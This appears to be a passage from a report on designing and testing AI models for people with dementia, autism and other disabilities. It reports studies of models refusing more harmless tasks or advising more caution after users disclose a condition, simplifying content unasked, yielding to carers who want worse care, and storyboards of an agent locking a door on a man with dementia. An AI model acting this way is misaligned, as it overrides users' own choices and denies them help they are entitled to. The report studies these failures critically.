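Perske had already conceded part of the first reply, accepting that protection at the right time can be benevolent and that risks should match what a person can do. The second reply is strong for dementia, but it doesn't address the premise about dignity. A later restatement, *40 Big Ideas*, adds that taking risks can give people a sense of agency, which they can have without remembering every mistake.

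His evidence is weaker than his argument, because he described what he saw on a tour and gave no accident figures. Still, one of his examples is useful. In a Swedish workshop, deaf men with intellectual disabilities worked on heavy lathes. They could not hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman taught them to watch for it instead of taking the lathes away. An assistant can similarly point out a risk that a person might otherwise miss.

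The doctors' case for protection can also be set out in four premises.

| Premise | Reply |
|---|---|
| Bad advice about health or money can cause serious and lasting harm | Many requests carry little risk, and many actions are easy to undo |
| People with cognitive impairment are less likely to notice an error | This varies with the person and the task, so a diagnosis is a poor guide to a single decision |
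| A relative or doctor would catch the error | They may be busy, approve without reading, or stand to gain from the outcome |
| One more check costs the user little | Checks add up, and a user who abandons the system loses its protection as well |

This argument is convincing when all four premises hold, as they might when a stranger persuades someone to transfer their savings and a trusted daughter is available to help. It fails for a change to a reminder, which the user can easily undo.

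Two storyboards from *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025) are harder to judge. Pat, who has memory impairment, insists on driving and dismisses stopping at a green light as a one-off. An AI agent then tells her and her son about two more errors from the same week. The dignity of risk is a poor defence here because Pat's driving also endangers other people. Telling her the facts is reasonable, but doing so in front of her son takes away her choice about whether to tell him.

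In the other storyboard, Felix has memory impairment and has wandered off before. While his wife is out shopping, the agent locks the front door as he approaches it, and alerts her. The lock may keep him from getting lost, but it could trap him in a fire, and he may not understand why the door won't open. The agent could restrict him less by asking where he is going and ringing his wife, but that may not be enough if he leaves anyway and she is half an hour away. The family should decide with Felix beforehand, while he can still take part, what the agent should do when he tries to leave.

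### How general assistants treat users who mention a disability

The systems in Meng and colleagues' study had deliberate safeguards for people with impairments. When a user mentions a disability, a general assistant may add restrictions that nobody designed.

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling a model that a user is autistic changes its advice. They gave six models everyday dilemmas with two options, such as joining colleagues for drinks or going home to rest, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. Across 345,000 responses, the models tended to give autistic users more cautious advice about social events, dating, confrontation and new experiences. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining a social invitation 74.4% of the time when the user mentioned autism and 15.5% of the time otherwise.

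The researchers repeated each dilemma ten times in each condition, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But mentioning autism made a significant difference in only half of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype they tested. The models are now old, and many autistic people have no cognitive impairment, so the percentages do not apply to people with dementia.

The researchers interviewed 11 autistic adults, who disagreed about the advice. One appreciated the caution because being pushed could lead to burnout. Another objected, "It's not helping you be you." A third thought a model was being condescending until she read its explanation, which was about the user's comfort. Each suggestion to stay at home may seem considerate, and a user who sees only their own answers can't tell that the model makes it nearly five times as often to autistic people. Developers should therefore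 count how often a model makes each recommendation as well as judge how it sounds.

Assistants may also simplify what they tell disabled users. In *I Am Not a Kiddo!*, Upadhyay, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models 500 questions in ten subjects. They asked each question on its own and after each of 26 different mentions of disability, which gave 65,000 pairs of answers. In one pair, a user asked for a derivation of the Black–Scholes equation, which is used to price financial options. When the user had first asked for help with a screen reader, the model left out all the equations, compared options to insurance and offered to explain the mathematics. Screen readers can read properly formatted equations aloud, so the user did not need this simplification.

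A hundred people compared pairs of answers without knowing which user had mentioned a disability. In 82.4% of 300 comparisons, they thought the answer to the user who hadn't mentioned one gave better access to the knowledge requested. They preferred the other answer in 3.6%.

The study's main automatic score is harder to interpret. The average loss of technical content was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the score counts losses without subtracting gains. If the second of two answers had 20% fewer equations half of the time and 20% more the other half, a score like this would show an average loss of 10%, even though the average number of equations had not changed. Upadhyay and colleagues generated one answer per condition and did not report how much two answers to the same plain question differ, so some of the 0.34 may be due to chance. Reading level, for which gains and losses do cancel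 out, fell by less than one US school grade.

Mentions of cognitive conditions made the tone more patronising than mentions of physical or sensory ones, but made little difference to how much content was lost. Some of those prompts also suggested that the user wanted plainer instructions, so part of the difference may have been appropriate. A smaller test found similar simplification in Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. The researchers had picked questions that caused trouble in the other models, so the test shows that commercial models can simplify this way, but not how often they do.

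Agents may also refuse more tasks when a user discloses a mental health condition. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave agents 176 harmless tasks and varied what they knew about the user. Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8% of the tasks with no information about the user and 38.1% with a short description of the user's job and hobbies. Adding "I have a mental health condition" raised this to 46.0%, so more than half of the total increase came from the ordinary description. The effects in other models were mostly smaller, and mentions of physical disability or chronic illness did not consistently reproduce them. The tasks were harmless counterparts of malicious ones, so refusals of everyday errands are probably much rarer.

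*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) reported that 21 older models made more errors and took a more negative tone when questions mentioned disability. This is weaker evidence because the paired questions were about different things. For example, one question was about how parents can support their children's education at home, and its pair was about children with vision impairments. The second question may be harder to answer well.

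Upadhyay and colleagues propose that the assistant adapt the format but keep the content unless the user asks for something simpler. For someone who says, "I have dementia, please use short sentences," the assistant should shorten its sentences and present one option at a time. It should still mention every option that matters, including refusing.

### A request to move money or skip a pill

Meng and colleagues recommend that safeguards vary with the person and the stakes, that systems explain why a check has appeared, and that users have a say in when other people are involved. They have not tested these recommendations, but an example shows how a developer could apply them.

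A woman with mild dementia asks her assistant to send her grandson £2,000 for a car, and her daughter disapproves. The assistant should consider what the woman has decided separately from what could go wrong. Her decision is clear. She might be too generous, but it is her money, and her daughter's disapproval is not a sign that she is confused. The risk depends on facts that the assistant can often check without questioning her judgment. The table compares her request with similar ones.

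| Request | Main danger | Help in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Send her grandson £20, as she often does | Very little | Send it and tell her |
| Send him £2,000 for a car | She may have sent it already | Check past payments, tell her what she will have left, and send it if she confirms |
| Send £2,000 to a new account after a phone call | Fraud, with little chance of getting the money back | Hold the payment, explain why, and offer to ring her grandson on his usual number |
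| Skip a vitamin tablet | Very little | Note it and stop the reminder for today |
| Skip a tablet that her doctor has marked as essential | Serious illness | Ask why, and offer to ring the pharmacist |

Under the act-ask-wait rule, the assistant should ask more often when an error would do more harm and be harder to undo. It also matters what triggers a check. Suppose a user makes 50 payments of over £100 a year and one of them is a fraud. If her daughter has to approve them all, 49 of the interruptions are needless. Now suppose the fraud involves a new account and she pays only five new accounts a year. Checking only payments to new accounts would catch the fraud with four needless interruptions. It would not catch a relative who pressures her for money, so the assistant also needs to notice unusual patterns in payments to people she knows.

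Suppose a woman with cognitive impairment asks an assistant to send a man £2,000. She needs to understand who will get the money, how much she will have left and whether she can get it back. The assistant should tell her these things one at a time, then ask her to explain the plan in her own words. Asking "You sent him £2,000 on Monday. Is this a second payment?" is more useful than asking her what day it is. One wrong answer doesn't show that she can't make the decision, so the assistant should try a different explanation, perhaps with the figures on screen, or wait until a time of day when she is more alert.

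An assistant's check of a user's understanding should depend on the stakes, whichever option she chooses. If the assistant tests her understanding only when she wants to skip a pill, it is testing whether she agrees with it. Taking the pill can also be a mistake, if she has forgotten that she took it an hour ago.

When a user with cognitive impairment skips a pill, her reason affects what help she needs. If she says she has already taken it, the assistant can suggest checking the pill box. If the pill makes her feel sick, reminding her every ten minutes would only annoy her, but the pharmacist may be able to suggest an alternative. If she believes she is no longer ill, the assistant can read her the doctor's note on what the pill is for. If she understands all this and still refuses, the assistant should record her refusal accurately and stop arguing. It can offer to tell the doctor, who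 may need to know.

Involving someone else is easiest to justify when a user with cognitive impairment has asked for it or agreed in advance. Without her agreement, there must be a danger of serious harm that would be hard to reverse, and good evidence that she doesn't understand the choice even with help or that somebody is pressuring or deceiving her. Danger to other people can also justify it. Neither her diagnosis nor a choice that others think foolish is enough on its own. The legal standards for deciding on her behalf are a separate question. The assistant should tell her first whom it will contact and why, and share no more than that person needs. If a payment would go to her grandson, the assistant should not ask him to approve it, and a daughter who expects to inherit the money may not be neutral either.

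Contacting a carer does not oblige the assistant to do what the carer wants. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, gave four models five prompts about dementia care, with increasingly strong signs that the writer expected agreement or had authority. A language model scored the 100 responses on seven criteria from nursing ethics. All four models did worse as these signs grew stronger, and Mistral Large's average fell from 6.0 to 0.2 out of 7. The last prompt also asked for help carrying out a plan, which may have lowered the scores because there is less reason to discuss ethics when answering such a request. Even so, an assistant should examine a confident instruction to hide someone's bank card as carefully as a hesitant one.

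Many of these disputes would be easier to resolve if the woman set her own rules while her dementia is mild. She might say, "Check with my daughter before I pay anyone new more than £500." The assistant should save the rule in her own words, with her reasons, and let her change it. Two years later, she may object every time the rule stops a payment, because she has changed her mind or forgotten why she made it. The assistant can repeat her explanation and ask whether she still wants the rule. If she doesn't, raising the limit a little would respect her wishes at small risk. Someone other than her daughter should talk it through with her before the assistant removes the rule for large payments.

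## Using what carers and records say about a user

When a user gives no signal, or one that nobody can interpret, an assistant may turn to a proxy, a person or predictive model that reports or decides on the user's behalf. A man's wife of forty years, for example, knows things about him that no device could work out from a switch press. But she also has her own wishes, and if the assistant records them as his, it will end up serving her instead of him.

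### Three standards and one dinner

Vegetarian for Life, a charity for older vegetarians and vegans, describes the case of Oscar, a vegan with dementia who now refuses vegetables and wants meat. His wife wants the staff to keep serving him vegan meals. Suppose an assistant orders his dinner.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) sets out a widely accepted order in medical ethics for making such decisions. Relatives and doctors should first follow what the patient said he wanted. If he never said, they should use substituted judgment, choosing what he would have chosen based on his values and past decisions. If they know nothing about these, they should act in his best interests, choosing what a reasonable person would think benefits him most.

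In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets Article 12 of the UN disability convention, on equal recognition before the law. It rejects making decisions for adults based on their best interests. If significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".

| Standard | Question for the assistant | Likely dinner | Main criticism |
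|---|---|---|---|
| Best interests | What would do Oscar most good? | Whatever he will eat and enjoy, within the limits of his health | Other people's values decide what counts as good |
| Substituted judgment | What would he have chosen before his dementia? | The vegan meal | It relies on a guess, and may hold him to values he has lost |
| Best interpretation of will and preferences | What do his words, actions and history show that he wants? | Probably meat, once somebody has told him what it is | There is little guidance on choosing between interpretations |

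The difference between the first and third standards can be small in practice. In England and Wales, for example, a court deciding on someone's best interests must consider the person's past and present wishes.

Philosophers disagree about substituted judgment. As Vegetarian for Life explains, Ronald Dworkin gave weight only to wishes that a person formed with full autonomy, so he would not serve Oscar the meatballs. Rebecca Dresser would listen to what Oscar wants now. Agnieszka Jaworska argues that people with dementia can still develop new interests, so a new taste could count. According to an article from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, it is indefensible to refuse pain relief to a frightened patient because of past commitments that mean nothing to her now. That seems right for pain relief, but the argument is less decisive for Oscar's dinner, especially if the kitchen can make a vegan meatball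 he likes.

The third standard is the vaguest. The legal scholar Paul Skowron points out that the Committee has said little about its content, and warns against treating the "best" interpretation as simply the true one. This matters for AI because, if only accuracy counted, there would be a case for treating the interpretation of the most predictive model as final.

The Committee's demand for significant efforts first is more useful to a developer. The Alzheimer's Society's *Making sure your diet and choices are respected as you get older* describes how a man called John found his father, a vegetarian for over 30 years, eating ham sandwiches in hospital. The father had dementia and had forgotten he was a vegetarian. An assistant could tell someone in the father's position that the sandwich is ham, remind him that he has not eaten meat for years, and offer cheese. If he takes the cheese, he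 had probably forgotten. If he keeps choosing ham after several reminders on different days, he may have changed his mind.

### How well relatives predict

Most of the evidence on proxies concerns medical treatment. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) summarises a systematic review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies. The patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and the proxies separately predicted their answers. The proxies were right about 68% of the time. Proxies the patient had chosen did no better than the legal next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

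Even high accuracy may not show that a proxy knows the person. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patient-proxy pairs considered a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. The proxies were right about 192 of the patients, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been more accurate. The proxies identified one of the five patients who would have refused it. Across four scenarios, kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.02 to 0.18.

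Results are similar for scenarios involving dementia or other brain disease. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% across studies, ranging from 33% to 100%.

The evidence conflicts on whether couples who have talked about these things do better. Shalowitz and colleagues' review found no benefit from discussion. Two studies in the dementia review did find one, including a study in which proxies listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. According to *I Wish I Knew*, talking may only make proxies less likely to say that they don't know. In *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, earlier conversations made people more confident that they were deciding correctly, although they could not entirely put their own wishes aside. An assistant should therefore pay little attention to how sure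 a carer sounds, and should instead ask what the person said and when.

All these studies asked people who could still answer for themselves to imagine being unable to, so they are little guide to what somebody with dementia wants now. Quality-of-life questionnaires come closer, because the person and the carer can both fill them in. Carers of people with dementia tend to give lower ratings than the people themselves do. In intellectual disability, carers usually agree with the person more about visible things, such as activities, than about feelings. These differences don't show who is right, since an exhausted carer may see things as worse than they are and the person may have forgotten a bad week. But the differences suggest relying on carers mainly for what they have seen, and continuing to ask the user how he feels.

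### Predicting wishes from data

If relatives predict a patient's wishes little better than a stranger who knows what most people want, a computer might do just as well as relatives. Shalowitz and colleagues tested a simple rule based on surveys of Americans. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and patients' proxies 78.4%. A patient preference predictor refines this idea by using a person's age, sex, religion and other characteristics to estimate what similar people would choose.

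*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first such predictor to use machine learning. The researchers trained three models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether a person would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The study tested only one yes-or-no question, and overall accuracy doesn't show how well a model identifies people whose wishes are unusual.

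Critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from other people's choices does not respect the patient as an individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes fine-tuning a language model on the person's own emails, posts, health records and answers to questions about treatment. Its example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, who left no instructions and whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing could suggest that she would accept it. The model would also estimate how sure she was, and how much she would have wanted her family involved. Developers could give more weight to medical material by training on it more often than on, say, her shopping history.

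Nobody has shown that a model can predict a person's treatment choices from their past writing, such as emails. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who propose the method, write in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that they have not yet completed or formally tested a detailed prototype. The nearest evidence comes from models that see a person's answers to similar questions. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng found that GPT-4, now an old model, correctly predicted about 70% of choices. In one experiment its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Predicting treatment choices from years of emails about other things is probably harder.

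Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the proposal fails whether or not the person wrote something relevant. If she did, relatives and doctors should read it. If she did not, the model will still give an answer that seems based on her own words but is drawn from what other people say. Marchegiani imagines a woman named Alice who spent most of her life in a church that forbids withdrawing life support. She had recently told a friend about her doubts but kept repeating the church's view to her family. A fine-tuned model would probably give the church's view, because it appears more often, and would lose when she said something, to whom, and whether she was joking.

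Marchegiani proposes a search tool that finds Alice's relevant statements on both sides and shows them word for word, with the date, the source and a link to the conversation. Earp and colleagues had already argued, in answer to other critics, that a predictor might also give reasons. They imagined one citing an email from 1990 in which a man said he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate. But the reason in that example comes from the email, so the example supports the search tool at least as well. The search tool has drawbacks too. It may miss relevant statements, it leaves the family to weigh conflicting ones, and it could show them messages about an affair or a friend's illness. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could check the results first.

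Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection that applies even to a perfectly accurate predictor. A person who deliberately states what should happen has made a decision, while a prediction is only evidence about one. After the episode with the ham, John's mother told him, "Please don't ever let me eat meat," and when she developed dementia too, he could tell the people who cared for her. Funer and Hempeler would like AI to help more people state such wishes in time. Earp and colleagues discuss having the model draft an advance directive (written instructions for future care) while the person can still edit it. This is promising, though people who are tired or find reading hard may approve whatever the draft contains, as some AAC users do with suggested sentences.

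Relatives and patients may also disagree about who should use a predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made decisions for a patient supported the idea of a predictor, but a common view was that they should determine how to decide, rather than the patient's preferences. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. Earp and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

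### When the carer gives the instructions

Often the carer is the one typing. The assistant's apparent user is then the daughter, while her mother lives with the result.

*When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as medical advisers on 450 cases based on clinical guidance for older adults, children and animals. A language model played the carer for up to five turns, and another judged the advice. In some conversations the carer asked neutral questions, and in others it kept asking for a worse course of action. The table covers cases in which a model had given appropriate advice when the carer asked neutrally.

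| Model | Gave inappropriate advice by turn five, neutral carer | Gave inappropriate advice by turn five, carer wanting worse care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |

Most of the inappropriate advice came after the first reply. When the carer wanted worse care, Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of first replies, and the total reached 42% by the second. A developer who tests only single replies would miss this increase. But the automatic judge may have overestimated the effect of the carer's preference. In a sample of matched conversations, that preference raised failures by 46.7 percentage points according to the judge's ratings, and by 20 and 16.7 points according to those of two medical trainees.

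For 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers also had the patient make the same request. It raised failures by 35.4 points when it came from the patient and 33.4 when it came from the carer, a difference that could easily be chance. A patient's wishes can reasonably influence their own care, so the benchmark may be too strict in counting giving way to the patient as a failure. A carer's wishes have no such claim, yet the models gave way to them about as much. The models asked what the patient wanted, or recommended finding out, in only 12.6% of the replies where they first gave way to the carer and in 17.5% of final replies that were still appropriate.

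An instruction to put the patient's care first helped somewhat. In the cases about children, where it was tested with carers who had a particular manner or worry, it cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failures by about 8 percentage points, to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's by about 15, to 42.1%. Developers should add such an instruction, but it will not solve the problem alone.

Kolb's study of dementia care found a similar weakness in nurses' questions. The study concerned fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait for a bus that never comes. The stops may calm residents without drugs or locked doors, but they also deceive them. A good answer would mention the deception, consider the individual resident, suggest honest alternatives first and warn against using the bus stop to save staff time. The prompts ranged from a neutral question to a request from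 a ward manager who had her team's support and wanted help installing a stop.

| Model | Neutral question | Nurse has heard it works | Nurse asks whether to introduce it | Manager wants help installing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Most of the drop in scores came with the manager's request, the only one that asked for practical help. The four models averaged 5.9 out of seven on the neutral question and still averaged 5.6 when a nurse with agitated residents asked whether to introduce the bus stop. The study is small, and each score is the average of five answers about a single practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models tested, did the scoring, and no human checked it. The result is a good reason to run a larger test that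 includes requests for help as well as requests for an opinion.

### Keeping the user's wishes apart from everyone else's

An assistant can reduce these problems by recording who said what, much as Marchegiani's search tool does. Oscar's record might look like this.

| Source | Entry | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar, letter, 2011 | "I gave up meat for the animals" | His own past view |
| His wife, 2 May | Wants him to have vegan meals | Her wish |
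| Care worker, 3 June | He left the vegetables and took a neighbour's meatball | An observation |
| Assistant, 3 June | Probably prefers meat now | A guess, to recheck |

If the assistant merged these into "Oscar: vegan", nobody could tell that the entry came from his wife, or that he had since done something that contradicted it. A profile that somebody else wrote has the same weakness. The assistant should also not count its own guesses as evidence.

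Fresh signals from the user should normally outweigh old records and other people's predictions. If a prediction is right 68% of the time, the odds that it is right are about 2 to 1. If a user's yes or no comes through correctly 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. So if a wife predicts yes, her husband signals no with a switch, and there is no other evidence, the odds are nearly 2 to 1 that he means no. The 68% comes mostly from questions about life-saving treatment, and she may well be more accurate about dinner, but she would have to be right more than 80% of the time for her prediction to outweigh his signal.

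The hardest exception is a person who intended an earlier instruction to bind her later self. *Personhood in the Age of Dementia* (Center for Practical Bioethics, 2025) describes a woman with dementia who has broken her hip. Her advance directive refuses all medical interventions, but she has fallen in love with another resident and tells the hospital staff, "I want to live." The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recommends that people specify in the directive when it takes effect and when it ends, which would help if she had done so. An assistant should give the doctors both her directive and her present words rather than settle the case itself. It should also ask them not to treat the directive as her only view, because letting her die cannot be reversed.

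When a carer and a user want different things, the right response depends on what kind of instruction the carer has given.

| Carer's instruction | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| "She's allergic to nuts" | Treat it as a safety fact, act on it at once and confirm it later |
| "Move her haircut to Tuesday" | Ask her first, unless she has agreed that he can manage her appointments |
| "Stop ordering him meat" | Tell Oscar about the request, ask what he wants and order that unless it would be dangerous |
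| "Tell her the bank is closed" | Decline to deceive her, and ask what the carer is worried about |

Some carers have legal authority over a particular matter, and the assistant may then have to follow their decision. It should still tell the user what is happening and record any objection. When a carer has no such authority, a useful first step is to ask the carer what the user has said about the matter, a question that Mishra and colleagues' models seldom generated.

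Users need a way to object that does not pass through the carer. The UN Committee holds that a person must be able to refuse, change or end support at any time, and that others must be able to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes. An assistant should therefore accept objections in a form the user can manage, such as pressing a switch once or pushing the tablet away, and show them to a contact other than the carer. The Committee lists fear, threats, deception and manipulation as signs of undue influence. If a woman agrees to everything while her son is in the room and to nothing after he leaves, someone other than her son should talk to her alone before the assistant acts on either set of answers.

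Each entry should also have a review date, because wishes change even in people who are well. In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), 15 people used five rounds of scenarios to train an AI agent to make decisions about their future care. Nine changed at least one preference during the training. Lifestyle preferences stayed stable, while those about the goals of care, pain and cost varied more. A developer might therefore review food choices once a year and treatment wishes every few months, or sooner after a fall, a new diagnosis or a move. When the date passes, the assistant should keep the old entry but stop treating it as settled, and ask Oscar again what he would like for dinner.

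## Evaluating an assistant with these users

A developer who builds in these protections still has to find out whether they work for the people who need them, and an overall error rate won't show this. Suppose an assistant's error rate is 2% for 95% of its users and 30% for the other 5%. The average is 3.4%, which sounds acceptable. If an update cuts the majority's rate to 1% and raises the minority's to 45%, the average falls to 3.2%, and the developer records an improvement. A small test may miss the minority altogether, since a random sample of 20 users has a 36% chance of including none of them.

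Ratings don't fill the gap, because users can mark an assistant down only for the errors they notice, as with the misread medicine labels. Suppose one assistant makes 10 errors in a week and its user notices 8, while another makes 20 and its user notices 3. The second assistant will probably get the better rating.

Carers' ratings have a different bias. A carer who wants a quiet evening may give top marks to an assistant that talks a resident out of going to the pub. If the resident no longer complains, there may be no evidence in the data against her rating. Here too, carers' reports of what they saw ("Did he ask to go out? What happened next?") are safer evidence than their ratings.

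### Five measures for AAC devices

Developers usually judge an AAC device by words per minute and typing errors. In a position paper, Frisch and colleagues propose several further measures but do not test them on a device.

| Measure | What it captures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning | Whether the message keeps the intended meaning in different words | A small change of wording can reverse the meaning and barely move the score |
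| The user's own judgment of fit | Whether the user thinks the message says what they meant | A tired user may accept a near miss, and some users cannot read the message |
| Success at a task | Whether the message got the user what they wanted | A helpful partner may have guessed |
| Effort | Switch presses, eye movements or self-reported strain | The least effort of all goes into a message the model wrote alone |
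| Review of one's own logs | How accurate past messages were, and how much say the user had in them | People forget what they meant, and a fluent sentence can come to seem like their own |

To measure similarity of meaning, Frisch and colleagues suggest using language models as judges, or embeddings, which turn sentences into numbers that software can compare. These methods rightly allow for differences in wording, but they may also miss small errors. Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, decided against using a model to judge descriptions of groceries because it might accept a slightly wrong answer, such as Coke Zero for Diet Coke. A developer could use automatic scores to sort thousands of messages, then have people read every message that contains a negation, a name or a number.

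Any score of this kind also requires a record of what the user meant. Researchers often ask people to copy set phrases, but copying is different from putting one's own thoughts into words. When people write freely, only they know what they meant. Frisch and colleagues recommend including phrases with rare words, or asking participants to write something they expect the system to handle poorly. Both methods test whether users can still say things the model would not predict.

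Task success is the easiest measure to explain, but it is also the most likely to be met by luck. If a woman asks for her scarf on a cold day, her husband may guess what she wants and fetch it before the device has finished speaking. A better test uses several scarves and a partner who doesn't know which one she likes.

Measures of effort should include the work of correcting mistakes. Suppose a whole-sentence prediction saves 20 switch presses when it is right and adds 30 when it is wrong, because the user has to delete it and start again. It saves effort overall only if it is right more than 60% of the time. Questionnaires about mental strain add some strain themselves, so a few questions at the end of a session are better than a form after every message.

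In a log review, the researcher can test the user's memory by mixing in a few suggestions that the user rejected at the time. If the user now claims them as their own words, their memory is a poor guide to the rest of the log. Reviewing messages on the day they are sent should help.

Some of what matters to AAC users lies outside the text. In a group conversation, an evaluator can measure how long it takes a user to get a turn, although only the user knows when they first wanted to speak. Frisch and colleagues would also interview the other people present, since an interjection timed by AI may strike them as odd. Voices are also hard to evaluate. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) points out that the usual tests rely on listeners who don't know the person. Somebody who has never spoken may also have no original voice to compare with. The paper calls for a new evaluation developed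 with AAC users.

### A test procedure

The same basic procedure suits a speaking device, a web agent or a reminder app.

1. Choose the tasks with people who use this kind of assistant, and let them decide which mistakes are serious. A developer may think little of a message that gets a friend's name wrong, while its sender finds it mortifying.
2. Fix each goal in advance and hide it from the model, as in the message-passing test. Users should choose some of the goals themselves and record them outside the assistant, for instance by pointing to a card. Include some unusual goals, because an assistant can reach the common ones by guessing.
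3. Run every task without any input from the user. Suppose a meal-ordering assistant gets 60% of dinners right with no signal at all, because most people like the same dish, and 75% right with the user's signals. The 75% looks respectable, but the signals have closed only 15 of the 40 points that guessing left open.
4. Run the tasks with the user, and count different kinds of failure separately.
5. In other sessions, plant errors and count how many the user catches.
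6. Report the results for each person before averaging anything.
7. Repeat the test at different times of day, some weeks later, and whenever the developer changes the model.

The fourth step needs four counts, each with its own denominator.

| Failure | Example | Count it as a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong action | It cancels the wrong appointment | Tasks on which it acted |
| Needless question | It asks "Which Anna?" when the user knows only one | Requests with one sensible reading |
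| Needless refusal | It won't read out the user's own letter | Requests it should have carried out |
| Override | It understands "book the pub" and suggests an evening in | Tasks where the user had made a clear choice |

A single success rate would hide how serious an assistant's failures are. Two assistants might each complete 80 tasks in 100, but one asks a needless question on the remaining 20 and the other sends the wrong message. The second assistant's failures are worse, because a wrong message could lose the user a friend, while a needless question is only tiresome.

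Overrides are the hardest to spot because they can look like misunderstandings. Matched pairs of tasks help distinguish the two. In each pair, the user makes the same request twice, but the second time the assistant's notes mention a diagnosis or a daughter's disapproval. If only the second request fails, the assistant understood the request well enough to carry it out.

### Planting errors

A developer can measure how many errors people miss by inserting known mistakes among correct results. Suppose a blind woman listens to 60 summaries of completed web forms, 15 of which contain a planted mistake. She rejects nine of the 15 bad ones and five of the 45 good ones. Her catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 84%, and her false-alarm rate is 11%. The developer needs both rates because someone who rejected every summary would catch every mistake.

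A user may not report or correct every error she notices. If she noticed nine of 15 errors, reported six and managed to correct four, her chance of catching and undoing an error is 27%. The act-ask-wait rule depends on that chance, so a developer who used the 60% she noticed would let the assistant act alone too often.

The planted mistakes should resemble the assistant's real ones, including omissions. They should be fairly rare, since people who find that half the results are wrong become more watchful than they would be at home. Participants have to know in advance that some results will be false. That warning probably makes them more careful, so the test may overestimate how many mistakes they would catch in daily life.

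Nobody should plant errors in real medicine schedules, payments or messages. A person with memory impairment might remember a false appointment and forget the correction, so it is kinder to use an invented person's calendar and correct each mistake immediately.

### What a small sample allows

An assistant that completes 30 trials without a serious misreading could still have a true misreading rate near 10%, because an assistant that seriously misreads one message in ten has about a 4% chance of making no such error in 30 trials. The table's second column gives the highest true rate at which an assistant would still complete every trial without a serious misreading at least 5% of the time. The last column assumes that a ten-word sentence takes six minutes, the time an average switch-scanning user needs.

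| Trials with no serious misreading | Highest true rate still plausible | Time for a switch user |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 1 hour |
| 30 | 9.5% | 3 hours |
| 100 | 3% | 10 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 30 hours |

Researchers can't reasonably ask a switch user for 30 hours of test sentences, so tests with these users have to be small. A small test is useful for finding faults, but finding none is weak evidence that there are none. An assistant that made no errors in 30 trials should therefore still ask the user to confirm a bank transfer.

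The figures also assume that the trials are independent and equally difficult, and a developer learns much less from 30 versions of the same lunch order. Spreading the trials over more people can hide a problem that affects only one of them. If ten people do three trials each, and the assistant misreads one person 30% of the time and the others never, there is a 34% chance that all 30 trials will be without errors. A small study may also include nobody who is affected. If a fault affects one user in ten, the chance of this is 28% with 12 participants.

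Even in a small study, individual results can show problems that the average hides. Suppose six people do 30 tasks each and succeed on 29, 29, 29, 28, 28 and 19. The average success rate is 90%, but the sixth person's is 63%, with a 95% confidence interval that reaches only about 80%. The developer should find out what goes wrong for that person before recruiting more people.

Fatigue takes longer to detect. If a woman succeeds on 27 of 30 tasks in the morning and 21 of 30 in the late afternoon, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. More sessions would show whether she does worse when tired, as long as the order of the tasks changes so that the hard ones don't always come last. For devices that adapt to tiredness or to a progressing illness, Frisch and colleagues suggest that users write a diary entry each time the device changes something, saying whether it should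 have done so. The entries reveal unwanted changes, but users have to write the most on the days when they are most tired.

### Photos taken by blind people

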